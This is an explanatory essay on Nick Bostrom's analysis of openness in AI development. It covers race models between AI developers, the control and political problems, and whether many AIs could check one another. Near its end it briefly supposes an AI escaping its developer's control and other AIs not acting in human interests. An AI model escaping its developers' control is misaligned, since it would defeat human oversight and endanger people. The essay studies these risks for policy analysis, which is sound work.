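# Nick Bostrom's analysis of openness in AI development and its effect on the AI race

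## The question Bostrom asked, and what openness does to the speed of AI progress

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the world is better off when organisations that develop artificial intelligence share their code, scientific ideas and safety methods, and disclose their capabilities and goals. His answer was mostly yes for the near term, but he was much less sure about the long term, because shared code and science could make the final race to build advanced AI closer and leave the leading team no time to make its system safe. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, and had written about the dangers of AI far beyond human ability in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He knew of no earlier academic work that dealt directly with openness in AI development.

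### The dispute over OpenAI

Outside academia the argument had already started. On 11 December 2015 a group of researchers and investors announced a new non-profit laboratory with funding pledges of $1 billion. In the announcement OpenAI (2015) promised to encourage its researchers strongly to publish papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". (The company later retreated from much of this.)

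OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, defended the plan in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy. Musk thought many AIs were probably better than a few. Altman expected OpenAI's AI to surpass human intelligence eventually, and said everyone would be able to use whatever the group developed. Levy asked whether that would also empower someone like Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most humans are good and that together they contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He thought nothing could counter a single, vastly more powerful AI if it went wrong or a bad actor controlled it.

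Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander responded with *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015). He asked readers to forget Dr. Evil and picture a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because he skips the testing. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair, because the best researchers would understand the stakes and join the careful team. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing. Openness would then mean "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research".

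Alexander stated that this assumes a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes very quickly from well below human level to far above it, and also assumes that such systems are hard to control. He granted that OpenAI's approach makes the most sense if progress is slow and control is easy, although he still doubted that the monopoly it guards against was so terrible. He also doubted that anyone would be able to use a powerful AI at all, whereas Musk and Altman were talking about who gets to use it.

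Bostrom took up the same dispute but considered many more effects. His paper first appeared as the institute's Technical Report 2016-1, and among the people he thanked for comments were Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of the AI company DeepMind. The journal *Global Policy* published it in 2017 (volume 8, issue 2, pages 135–148). In the journal version Bostrom describes his aim as modest. Since definitive answers to such a question are usually out of reach, he sets out to introduce relevant considerations and say something about how plausible and weighty each one is. The paper gives a list of effects instead of a yes or no, and for several of them it doesn't determine whether the effect is positive or negative.

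### What Bostrom means by openness

Unless he specifies otherwise, Bostrom uses "openness" to mean releasing all relevant source code and platforms into the public domain, continuously and as promptly as practicable, and publishing freely about the algorithms, insights and ideas that come out of the research. He assesses openness about safety techniques, capabilities and an organisation's goals separately because their consequences differ.

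Bostrom describes openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", each of which can vary by degree. When he wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented new work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. Ideas also spread when staff and interns changed employers. This was a high degree of openness, but far from the maximum. Bostrom points out that a laboratory could install always-on webcams and microphones so that outsiders could follow research conversations and management meetings, or hire out its employees as consultants to rival groups. The legal scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) similarly break AI into components, from computing power to labour, and treat the openness of each as a spectrum with its own trade-offs.

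Bostrom asks whether somewhat more openness than there is now would be good for the world. He does not compare a fully open world with a fully closed one. He also leaves out of his final assessment the private reasons a laboratory may have to publish, such as recruitment, prestige or the chance to compare its work with outside standards.

### How he judges the long term

Bostrom judges long-term effects by how they bear on two problems that extremely advanced AI would raise. The control problem is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people or institutions empowered by such AI use it for the common good. Solving one would not solve the other, since a tyrant could use a perfectly obedient system.

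Bostrom judges outcomes by two standards. On a person-affecting standard, the effects on people alive now are mainly what matter. On a time-neutral standard, the well-being of all generations counts equally. Because future generations could include an enormous number of people, the overriding concern is then existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

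The two standards can disagree sharply. For example, a ten-year delay to superintelligence that lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point is excellent by the time-neutral standard. But if superintelligence would have prevented most deaths, the delay looks terrible by the person-affecting standard, because nearly a tenth of the people now alive would die during the wait.

Openness could affect the control and political problems by speeding up AI development, by making the race between developers closer, and by drawing more outsiders into the work. Bostrom puts the most weight on the last two. Speed comes first here because it follows directly from his analysis of the near term.

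### Does sharing speed up research?

Releasing existing techniques freely lets more people benefit from them. Code and knowledge of algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and an extra copy costs almost nothing. Bostrom expects only a small gain from this, since so much was already public.

In the long run, someone has to pay for new research. Bostrom draws on a tradition in economics that goes back to Joseph Schumpeter and contrasts static efficiency (making the best use of existing ideas) with dynamic efficiency (producing new ones at a good rate). A firm that patents an algorithm or keeps it secret can charge far more than a copy costs, so some people who would have benefited go without, which is a static loss. But the prospect of that profit may be why the firm paid for the research. A law, regulation or professional norm that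 pushes every developer towards sharing reduces that profit and could slow AI progress.

How openness affects the speed of AI progress depends on which incentives for research survive, and Bostrom finds quite a few. Firms do original research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the skill they need to understand and apply what others discover. Copying takes time and effort, so an originator has a head start even when the idea is free to all, and being the first to know that something has become feasible can be worth money. An originator may also own a complementary asset, which gains value from the new idea. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach its own difficult ore and profits from it even if competitors copy the method. In software, a firm can give a program away and sell the support. Laboratories also have a selfish reason to be open, because able young researchers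 want to build a reputation and prefer employers who let them publish.

An open regime would also cut some costs. Innovators would no longer have to negotiate their way through overlapping patents, and research groups would duplicate less of one another's work. Bostrom does not think anyone can say in general whether openness would speed up or slow down progress overall. He adds that a slight slowdown could still leave people better off, because existing tools would spread faster and more cheaply, but a large slowdown would eventually outweigh that gain.

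When a single laboratory chooses to share more than its commercial interest would dictate, its competitors can still keep secrets and take out patents. The general incentive to invest therefore stays roughly the same, and the laboratory's published work adds to progress. (Bostrom assumes that the money the laboratory forgoes would otherwise have been spent on consumption with no effect on technology.) But in a growth model that the economist Gilles Saint-Paul published in 2003, free innovations can, for some parameter values, crowd out so much commercial research that growth falls. Bostrom's best guess is that voluntary openness speeds progress, especially in theory and in process innovations, and less reliably where the free work competes directly with a commercial product. OpenAI as its founders described it, a donor-funded laboratory that would publish its research, comes close to his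 favourable case. He calls the effect of outside pressure to publish, such as a government mandate, ambiguous.

### Is faster progress good in the near term?

Bostrom thinks faster AI progress would, in expectation, do more good than harm. He notes that automated vehicles might eventually save many of the roughly 1.2 million people who die on the roads each year, and he cites a McKinsey estimate that put the economic impact of AI-related technologies at several trillion dollars a year by 2025. He weighs these benefits against autonomous weapons, cyber attacks, surveillance of dissidents, and accidents in complex systems that people no longer fully oversee. These risks would justify exceptions to openness if developers could open up only the harmless applications, and he agrees that nobody should publish the code for autonomous weapons. But basic research is harder to separate in this way.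 Work on deep learning is exciting because its methods apply to a very wide range of tasks, including harmful ones.

Bostrom treats AI's effect on jobs and inequality as a continuation of earlier automation, which badly hurt many workers at first but later brought large gains in health, income and life expectancy. Free software might also reduce some inequalities, although people with technical skill may gain the most from it. He concludes that faster AI progress is net positive in the near term, and that from this near-term perspective almost any increase in openness is desirable.

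This half of the near-term case is less well supported than the economic half. Bostrom pairs each harm with a possible benefit of the same kind (better surveillance might suppress crime, automated weapons might spare civilians), but this shows only that the net effect could be good or bad. His view that the benefits outweigh the harms rests, as he says, on extrapolating from past technology and past growth. Readers who suspect that AI will differ from earlier automation even in the medium term will find little here to change their minds.

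### What extra speed does in the long term

If openness brings advanced AI somewhat sooner, its benefits also start sooner. Bostrom notes that almost 1% of the human population dies each year. If there is a substantial probability that superintelligence would sharply reduce the death rate, even a modest change in its arrival date matters a great deal on the person-affecting standard, and it also matters to anyone who discounts the future heavily. An earlier start is not clearly important on the time-neutral standard, where what matters is whether humanity gets through the transition safely at all.

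Earlier arrival also leaves less time to prepare, and Bostrom argues that openness is unlikely to speed up safety research enough to compensate. Safety researchers are likely to share most of their work anyway, so a general move towards openness gives them less that is new. As an invented example, if advanced AI is ten years away at the current pace, extra openness might make capability research 10% faster and safety research 4% faster. Advanced AI would then arrive after about 9.1 years, when safety researchers would have done about 9.5 years of work at the old pace, roughly half a year less than they would have done without the extra openness. The gap could widen if safety work is harder to divide among many scattered contributors, a possibility Bostrom raises in a note.

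Institutions, methods of coordination and perhaps human cognitive ability might also improve over time, and an early arrival of advanced AI would leave less time for that preparation. Bostrom also thought that the safety field was probably growing faster than the capability field when he wrote. If that growth did not depend on the pace of AI itself, slower progress would let safety take up a larger share of the total effort before the critical moment. He declines to say whether an earlier arrival would be better or worse for the political problem, since that depends on social and geopolitical changes that nobody can forecast well.

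Even on the time-neutral standard, there is one reason to favor faster AI progress. Each year without superintelligence exposes humanity to other existential risks, among which Bostrom lists nuclear war, synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology. (Asteroids and other natural dangers are too improbable over a few decades to matter.) If superintelligence removed these risks, its earlier arrival would shorten the exposure. The argument holds only if advanced AI does reduce the other risks, which may depend on whether the world that follows has one coordinating authority or many independent powers.

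Bostrom judges faster AI progress to be good by the person-affecting standard and uncertain by the time-neutral one. He gives this effect little weight because he does not expect marginal increases in openness to change the speed of AI development more than modestly, though he offers little argument for that expectation. It is also in slight tension with his conclusion, where he calls acceleration "an especially important consideration" for anyone who strongly privileges people alive today. The two statements are compatible if the stakes are so large that even a small change in timing matters. But then speed is minor only by the time-neutral standard, and someone who cares mainly about existing people should not dismiss it.

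### Bostrom's later work on timing

A decade later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worked out how soon people alive today should want superintelligence. He adopted the person-affecting standard throughout and started from the 170,000 people who die every day. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, so launching it immediately raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97%.

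If waiting can make the launch safer, the best delay in years is

t* = (1/r) · ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of a little over nine years. With a starting risk of 20% it gives about eight months.

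In a distinction that bears on openness, Bostrom separates the time until the technology exists from any pause between that point and full deployment. He expects safety work to go fastest just after a capable system exists, when researchers can study the system itself and use it to help them. Small changes to the length of the pause therefore plausibly matter more than equally small changes to the arrival date. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but insists that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

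Critics objected to the standard used in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent. In the paper's forum discussion, Jan Kulveit objected that existing people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that counting life-years omits these wishes. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, and was working out what one component of a fuller view implies. He had planned a companion analysis from the standpoint of existential risk but set it aside, so the later paper does not revise the time-neutral half of the 2017 conclusion about speed.

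In 2017, the person-affecting standard favoured openness because it would bring advanced AI sooner. By 2026, however, Bostrom had given a reason to value a frontrunner's lead under the same standard. Among the ways to pause, he finds it relatively attractive for the frontrunner to spend its lead on precautions, and he warns that close competition leaves less room for this. He estimated the current lead at a few months, whoever held it. If openness shortens such leads, people alive today may lose more from losing the chance to pause than they gain from getting advanced AI earlier.

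## How shared code and science could make the race closer and less safe

AI developers differ in their algorithms, computing power and data. If everyone can use the same algorithms, or even the same source code, computing power and data are the main differences left. Bostrom therefore expects openness to bring more developers near the frontier and shrink the leader's margin over the next developer. His claim concerns the final stages of the race to superintelligence, when extra time is most useful to the leader.

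Sharing algorithms helps others catch up when the leader publishes, but it can widen the gap when a smaller developer does. Suppose a small laboratory's algorithms are three times as efficient as a large company's, but the company has four times the computing power. The company is ahead by a third. If the laboratory publishes its algorithms and the company adopts them, the company is ahead by a factor of four. Bostrom's expectation that openness would make the race closer is reasonable for the field as a whole, but it can fail where the developers with the best ideas are short of hardware.

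### What a leader can do with a lead

Bostrom argues that a close race removes the option to pause for safety work. Some necessary part of the control mechanism may depend on the particular AI system, so that nobody can invent or install it until the rest of the system is highly developed. In his example, the control work takes six months after the AI is otherwise finished. A team with a one-year lead can do this work and still launch first, but a team with a two-month lead that stops to do it gives up first place to someone less careful, and perhaps also its influence over everything that follows.

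The other option is to accept a slower but safer system. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In a close race, a team that accepts this handicap may lose its lead. A coalition well ahead in technology or computing power could use the slower system until better control methods removed the handicap. Even if safe AI always remained less efficient, the leader could use the time to arrange enough global coordination to stop others from launching the faster, less desirable kind.

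The two examples require very different leads. If AI efficiency doubled every six months, a hundredfold handicap would set a project back by more than three years. A leader only a few months ahead would lose its lead by accepting that handicap, with or without openness. Extra openness therefore matters most for precautions that take about as much time as the lead provides, and a pause of a few months is a more realistic case than a hundredfold slowdown.

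A larger pool of competitors is also more likely to contain one team that, like Scott Alexander's Dr. Amoral, will go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each team independently had a 10% chance of being that careless, the chance of at least one careless team would be 19% with two teams, 41% with five and 88% with twenty. Coordination gets harder too, because an agreement to go slowly fails if a single capable team stays out of it.

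### A model of the race

A race can become dangerous even if no team is unusually reckless. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed this with a model in which *n* teams compete to build the first AI. The model has these parts:

- **Capability.** Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from 0 to *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- **Safety.** Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.
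- **Disaster.** The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- **Enmity.** A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins. At *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone.

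If no team knows any capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/*µ*. The team also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The disaster risk is therefore

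1 − *µ*/(*en*) when *µ* < *en*, and 0 otherwise.

When *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, teams in a two-team race choose complete safety, but teams in a five-team race choose a safety level of 0.4, which carries a 60% risk of disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses safety *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The weakest teams therefore take the largest risks.

If everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses safety Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must reduce its own safety below *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when these two amounts are equal, at *s* = Δ/*e*. This formalizes Bostrom's point about slack, since the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead.

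The formulas give these disaster risks:

| Teams (*n*) | Capability range (*µ*) | Enmity (*e*) | No information | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows all capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include shared code, so applying it to openness takes some interpretation. On a natural reading, openness lets more teams compete (a higher *n*) and makes their capabilities more alike (a lower *µ*). Both changes raise the risk in the table. Openness could also reduce the risk by lowering enmity, since Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to build trust. But enmity would have to fall a lot to offset the other two changes. For example,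 with five teams, *µ* = 1 and no information, it would have to fall from 1 to 0.2 to bring the risk back to zero.

The number *µ* also combines two things, the spread of capabilities and how much capability counts compared with skipping precautions, because dropping all precautions always adds exactly 1 to a team's score. Shared code might also change how much a team gains by skipping precautions, but the model doesn't show how.

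More teams usually mean more risk, but there can be an exception when teams know only their own capability. The danger then comes from weak teams winning, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once *µ* exceeds about 3.8. The risk is only about 5% by that point, so the exception does little to weaken Bostrom's argument.

The percentages follow from the chosen units and are not forecasts. The model also greatly simplifies the race by assuming that teams choose their safety level once and cannot make agreements or improve their capability, and that only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

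### Does a larger lead make the race safer?

Later models mostly support the link between closer competition and greater risk. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled firms racing to reach artificial general intelligence. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, as more firms enter the race in their model, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety.

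Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the Armstrong model for two states so that the loser's system can be dangerous too. If the loser also runs risky tests, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it invests less in safety. Safety can fall by half when winner and loser contribute equally to the risk, enmity is at its maximum, and the states have no information about capabilities. This adds to the case against openness, because shared code would let more of the eventual losers test powerful systems.

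In the Armstrong model, a disaster is never worse than the victory of a hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows it to be much worse. In its model, two states choose whether to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Nearly equal states are the most tempted to race, as Bostrom would expect. But if both states consider catastrophe bad enough, each prefers to pause, even without a large lead. Bostrom's concern that a close race would prevent a pause therefore depends on at least one capable competitor caring too little about catastrophe or doubting that it will happen. There might not be such a competitor in a race between two states, but this is much harder to rule out with twenty developers.

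Roussel and colleagues also describe a case in which the leader is far enough ahead to pause, but the laggard keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake.

How a laggard behaves also depends on how hostile it is to the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, which openness could help it do. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap lowers risk between states with little enmity but raises it between bitter enemies. The comfortable lead Bostrom prefers is therefore safest when rivals are not desperate to avoid defeat.

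### What if every laboratory published everything at once?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan found that if every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, all of them slow to the pace they would choose together. This seems to contradict Bostrom's conclusion.

Gan's model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future earnings of all of them. Each laboratory therefore gets the whole benefit of its own speed but takes into account only part of the danger it creates.

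In the main scenario, three competing laboratories spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. They get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If they all followed a rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would spend 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% probability of catastrophe. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses it as an illustration, not an estimate.

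Immediate publication removes both reasons to race. Each finding advances every laboratory equally, so none improves its chance of winning the prize. A laboratory's research also changes the common arrival date and the common danger in the same proportion, so the laboratory weighs the full danger against the benefit of arriving sooner. If laboratories kept their research private but did not compete for the prize, the probability of catastrophe would be 12%. Complete publication lowers it to 6%, the same as under the common rule.

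Gan's model of complete openness reverses Bostrom's result because it assumes that no laboratory can turn shared knowledge into a private lead. All laboratories in the model finish on the same date, whatever each one contributes. In Bostrom's argument, laboratories have the same algorithms but still decide separately when to launch and which precautions to take, so a careful team that stops for six months can be overtaken.

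In the Armstrong model, when *µ* is close to zero, all teams have nearly identical capabilities, and the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. Equality is the worst case in this model because any team can still get ahead by being less safe, but it is the best case in Gan's model, where no team can get ahead by any means.

Gan also fixes the safety share of computing power at 5%, so a laboratory cannot gain time by neglecting safety. The number of laboratories is fixed too, which excludes the newcomers that Bostrom expects openness to attract. Gan acknowledges that real releases come with delays, that laboratories keep some research private, and that findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Delays and private research restore some of the race between laboratories. When research is private, catastrophe becomes more likely in Gan's model as the number of laboratories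 grows, which is consistent with Bostrom's analysis. The probability is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four.

Gan's result is closer to what would happen under a general rule requiring sharing, which Bostrom thought might slow research. In Gan's model, such a rule does slow research, and the delay is welcome because it leaves more time for safety research. A single laboratory that publishes while its rivals keep their secrets does not create these conditions. Bostrom's argument therefore still largely holds for this kind of partial openness, which is the kind he mainly considers.

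### Why would a developer share, and who would join the race?

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) treats sharing as a strategic choice in a winner-takes-all research race, whereas the Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Gan models do not explain why a developer would share. Developers can be fully open, closed or partly open, for example by releasing open weights (a model's trained numerical parameters, which anyone can download and run).

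Mladenovic and colleagues prove that when choices are all-or-nothing and nobody randomises, determining whether a non-trivial equilibrium exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method can settle every large case efficiently. There may be no simple rule for which mixture of open and closed developers is stable. Their analysis covers when sharing makes strategic sense for a developer, not how much risk it creates for everyone else.

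Sharing may also change who takes part in the race. In a LessWrong forum discussion, *how do open ai models affect incentive to race*, one commenter suggests that open models weaken the profit motive for racing but can strengthen the strategic motive. The Chinese government, for instance, might consider itself too far behind to compete, but decide to spend much more on AI if its researchers came close to the frontier by studying an open model. This is speculation, but the formal work doesn't address the possibility, because Emery-Xu and colleagues and Gan fix the number of competitors in advance.

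### Does openness about capabilities make the race worse?

A developer can disclose what its systems can do without revealing how to build them. Bostrom notes that in the Armstrong model such disclosure would still make the race more dangerous on average. With two teams, *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both capabilities are public.

With private knowledge, a winner is risky only if its capability is low, which means every other team must be weak too. This quickly becomes unlikely as the range of capabilities widens. With public knowledge, the second team only has to be close behind the leader for the winner to be risky, which is more common. But Armstrong and colleagues found that disclosure can help when both enmity and *µ* are low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 78% with private knowledge and 67% with public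 knowledge.

Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that the result also depends on luck. In the Armstrong model the team with the highest score always wins. They replaced this rule with one in which state *i* beats state *j* with probability

e^(*m* *k*ᵢ) / (e^(*m* *k*ᵢ) + e^(*m* *k*ⱼ))

Here e is the mathematical constant, *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, and *m* measures how decisive a small advantage in *k* is. When *m* = 0, each state is equally likely to win. As *m* grows without limit, the probability that the state with the higher *k* wins approaches 1.

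With public information in this model, states that turn out to be far apart compete less, but those that turn out to be close cut back sharply on safety. In the main example, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous above it. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader about a 65% chance of winning. Disclosure therefore does harm only when small leads matter a good deal, though they need not decide the race on their own.

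Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile production, and the United States quickly built up its own missiles because it believed it was behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of that build-up. Openness had the opposite effect in the case of Sputnik, whose public launch, also in 1957, led President Eisenhower to give new priority to an American satellite programme that he had allowed to fall behind. These cases make the mechanisms plausible, but they are weak evidence for the model as a whole because each illustrates only one combination of secrecy and distance between rivals.

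Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to be most decisive in the final stages of a race, when the remaining steps are clear. Bostrom is also concerned about the final stages, so their result supports his warning there, but it suggests that disclosure is beneficial earlier. Their model has only two states and treats capabilities and disclosure as given. It also excludes agreements, under which each side might adjust its behaviour to what it sees the other doing.

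Agreements to slow down could make disclosure valuable even late in the race. Gan describes a 2026 model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, in which two firms decide how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Disclosure between close rivals is therefore most dangerous when they have no way to agree to slow down. To keep to such an agreement, each needs to know roughly how far the other has got.

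## Effects on power, outside scrutiny and trust, and the verdict on each kind of openness

A closer race would also affect who holds power after advanced AI arrives, because it is harder for one developer to become strong enough to keep the benefits for itself when many are near the frontier. Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, and Bostrom accepts it as an advantage of openness. Its value depends on whose preferences would prevail if a small group took control.

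The advantage of a close race is greatest for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. A future civilisation's resources could be so vast that a tiny share would provide almost anything one person wants. Getting some share then matters far more than getting a large one, and a close race makes it more likely that the benefits spread widely. Bostrom therefore finds a close race easier to defend on the person-affecting standard, though people alive today would also suffer if the leader had no time to pause.

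### Why a divided world could be dangerous

Openness would also make a singleton less likely. Bostrom uses this term for a world order in which one coordinated agency makes the highest-level decisions. It could be a worldwide dictatorship, a democratic world government, or any other arrangement that solved the main problems of global coordination. He treats the singleton separately from rule by a small group because someone can oppose such rule and still want the world to be able to act together.

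The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several independent actors hold advanced AI and no agency coordinates them. One danger is that a future technology may make attack much easier than defence. For example, mature biotechnology might make it cheap to engineer an organism that devastates the natural environment, while protection against it stays extremely expensive. With enough independent actors, somebody would probably release it eventually, perhaps by accident, in a war or during a blackmail attempt. Bostrom doesn't predict that this will happen. But superintelligent AI could produce many new technologies, and a world that cannot coordinate would be in danger if even one of them made destruction much easier than protection.

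Bostrom also worries about digital minds, meaning AI workers whose own welfare matters. If the electricity and hardware for one such worker cost $1 an hour and its work earned $5, owners would keep making copies until competition pushed the earnings down to $1, with every copy working as hard as it could. A country that passed laws to protect digital workers would lose business to countries that didn't, because software moves easily across borders. Bostrom admits that the long-run result is hard to predict, but he sees no good reason to trust that the most competitive programs would also be the happiest or the most morally valuable.

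Bostrom thinks these political effects of a closer race are probably negative on balance from the standpoint of minimising existential risk. This argument is less convincing than his argument about pausing, because a permanent global tyranny could also destroy humanity's potential. A bad group could use the same lead to take over the world that a well-meaning group would use to unite it, and Bostrom does not estimate how likely either outcome is. His case is stronger if a few AI powers could set up a singleton by agreement, which he thinks may be easier when fewer actors have to agree.

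### Whether hardware or ideas are scarce

Openness could strengthen or weaken the governments, companies and wealthy people who are powerful today. If everyone has the best algorithms, the developers with the most computing power have the advantage. Bostrom thought computing power was fairly widely distributed, easy to buy and partly controllable by governments, whereas one laboratory might make a crucial breakthrough in algorithms by luck. If hardware is the bottleneck, openness therefore makes the distribution of influence over AI more like that of existing wealth and political power. Some people would prefer that to control by whichever laboratory made the breakthrough.

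Computing power is now more concentrated than this argument suggests. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Bostrom's argument relies on it being harder for one company to control most of the hardware than to make a breakthrough, and that may still be true. But if hardware is the bottleneck, sharing algorithms would mainly help a few large American companies and whoever can rent or regulate their machines.

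The effect is different if ideas are the bottleneck. When every developer has to discover everything alone, large groups have a big advantage, and Bostrom illustrates this in a footnote with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each idea arrives independently at rate *r* per researcher-year. A lone researcher finds all of them within *y* years with probability

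(1 − e^(−*ry*))^*k*

and a group of *n* researchers who pool their work does so with probability

(1 − e^(−*rny*))^*k*.

Suppose *r* = 0.1, *y* = 5 and *k* = 5. The lone researcher has a 39% chance of finding any particular idea but only a 0.94% chance of finding all five. For ten researchers working together, the chances are 99.3% and 96.7%. The group is ten times as large but about 100 times as likely to succeed. If building the AI took one idea, the group would be only 2.5 times as likely to succeed.

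Openness could improve the lone researcher's chances in a race between the two. If both start with no ideas and keep their discoveries secret, the lone researcher finishes first about 0.15% of the time. If four of the five ideas are public, the lone researcher finds the fifth first about 9% of the time. So if hardware is already plentiful and only a final insight is missing, openness makes a small group more likely to gain control of the future, which is what Musk wanted to prevent. Bostrom did not know which bottleneck would matter, and he left open how openness would affect existing powers.

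### Hibbard's case for openness

In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied to Alexander's warning about Dr. Amoral. He argued for openness because he expected the first human-level AI to need computing power that only a few institutions have. Since this AI would already use that power fairly efficiently, neither its resources nor its efficiency could suddenly grow much. It would also have to interact with the world to gain knowledge, which takes time and is hard to hide. Governments could therefore find and stop a secret project, provided that public opinion strongly demanded transparency.

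Hibbard did not expect openness to produce many equally powerful AIs. He thought early systems would earn money that paid for more intelligence, so a few large ones would shape the world. He wanted transparency so that the public could oversee them. He most feared that companies would use conversational AI to manipulate people on a large scale. He also asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good was good if Dr. Good worked in secret.

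The figures from Epoch AI fit Hibbard's expectation that few institutions would have enough hardware. If he is right, openness is much less likely to help a careless outsider build dangerous AI unnoticed. It could still shrink the leader's margin over the other large institutions. His argument also does little to answer Bostrom's concern about the option to pause. Companies don't necessarily have to publish their code for the public to oversee what they use AI for.

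### Could many AIs keep one another in check?

Altman hoped that many AIs would restrain a bad actor, and a similar argument can be made about the control problem. If one AI escapes its developer's control, other AIs of similar ability could limit the damage. Bostrom calls this "quite problematic" as an argument for openness. The other AIs might not be under human control either, or might not act in human interests. Similarly, competition among many modern humans did little to help the other human species that once lived alongside them.

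If developers use the same code, their AIs may have the same control flaw. Openness could give the world more AIs but make them more alike, so Bostrom cannot tell whether it would increase diversity overall.

Recent measurements show that even separately developed models share many failures. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Two models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on that leaderboard and 7 on another. But the more accurate models made similar mistakes even when their companies and designs differed.

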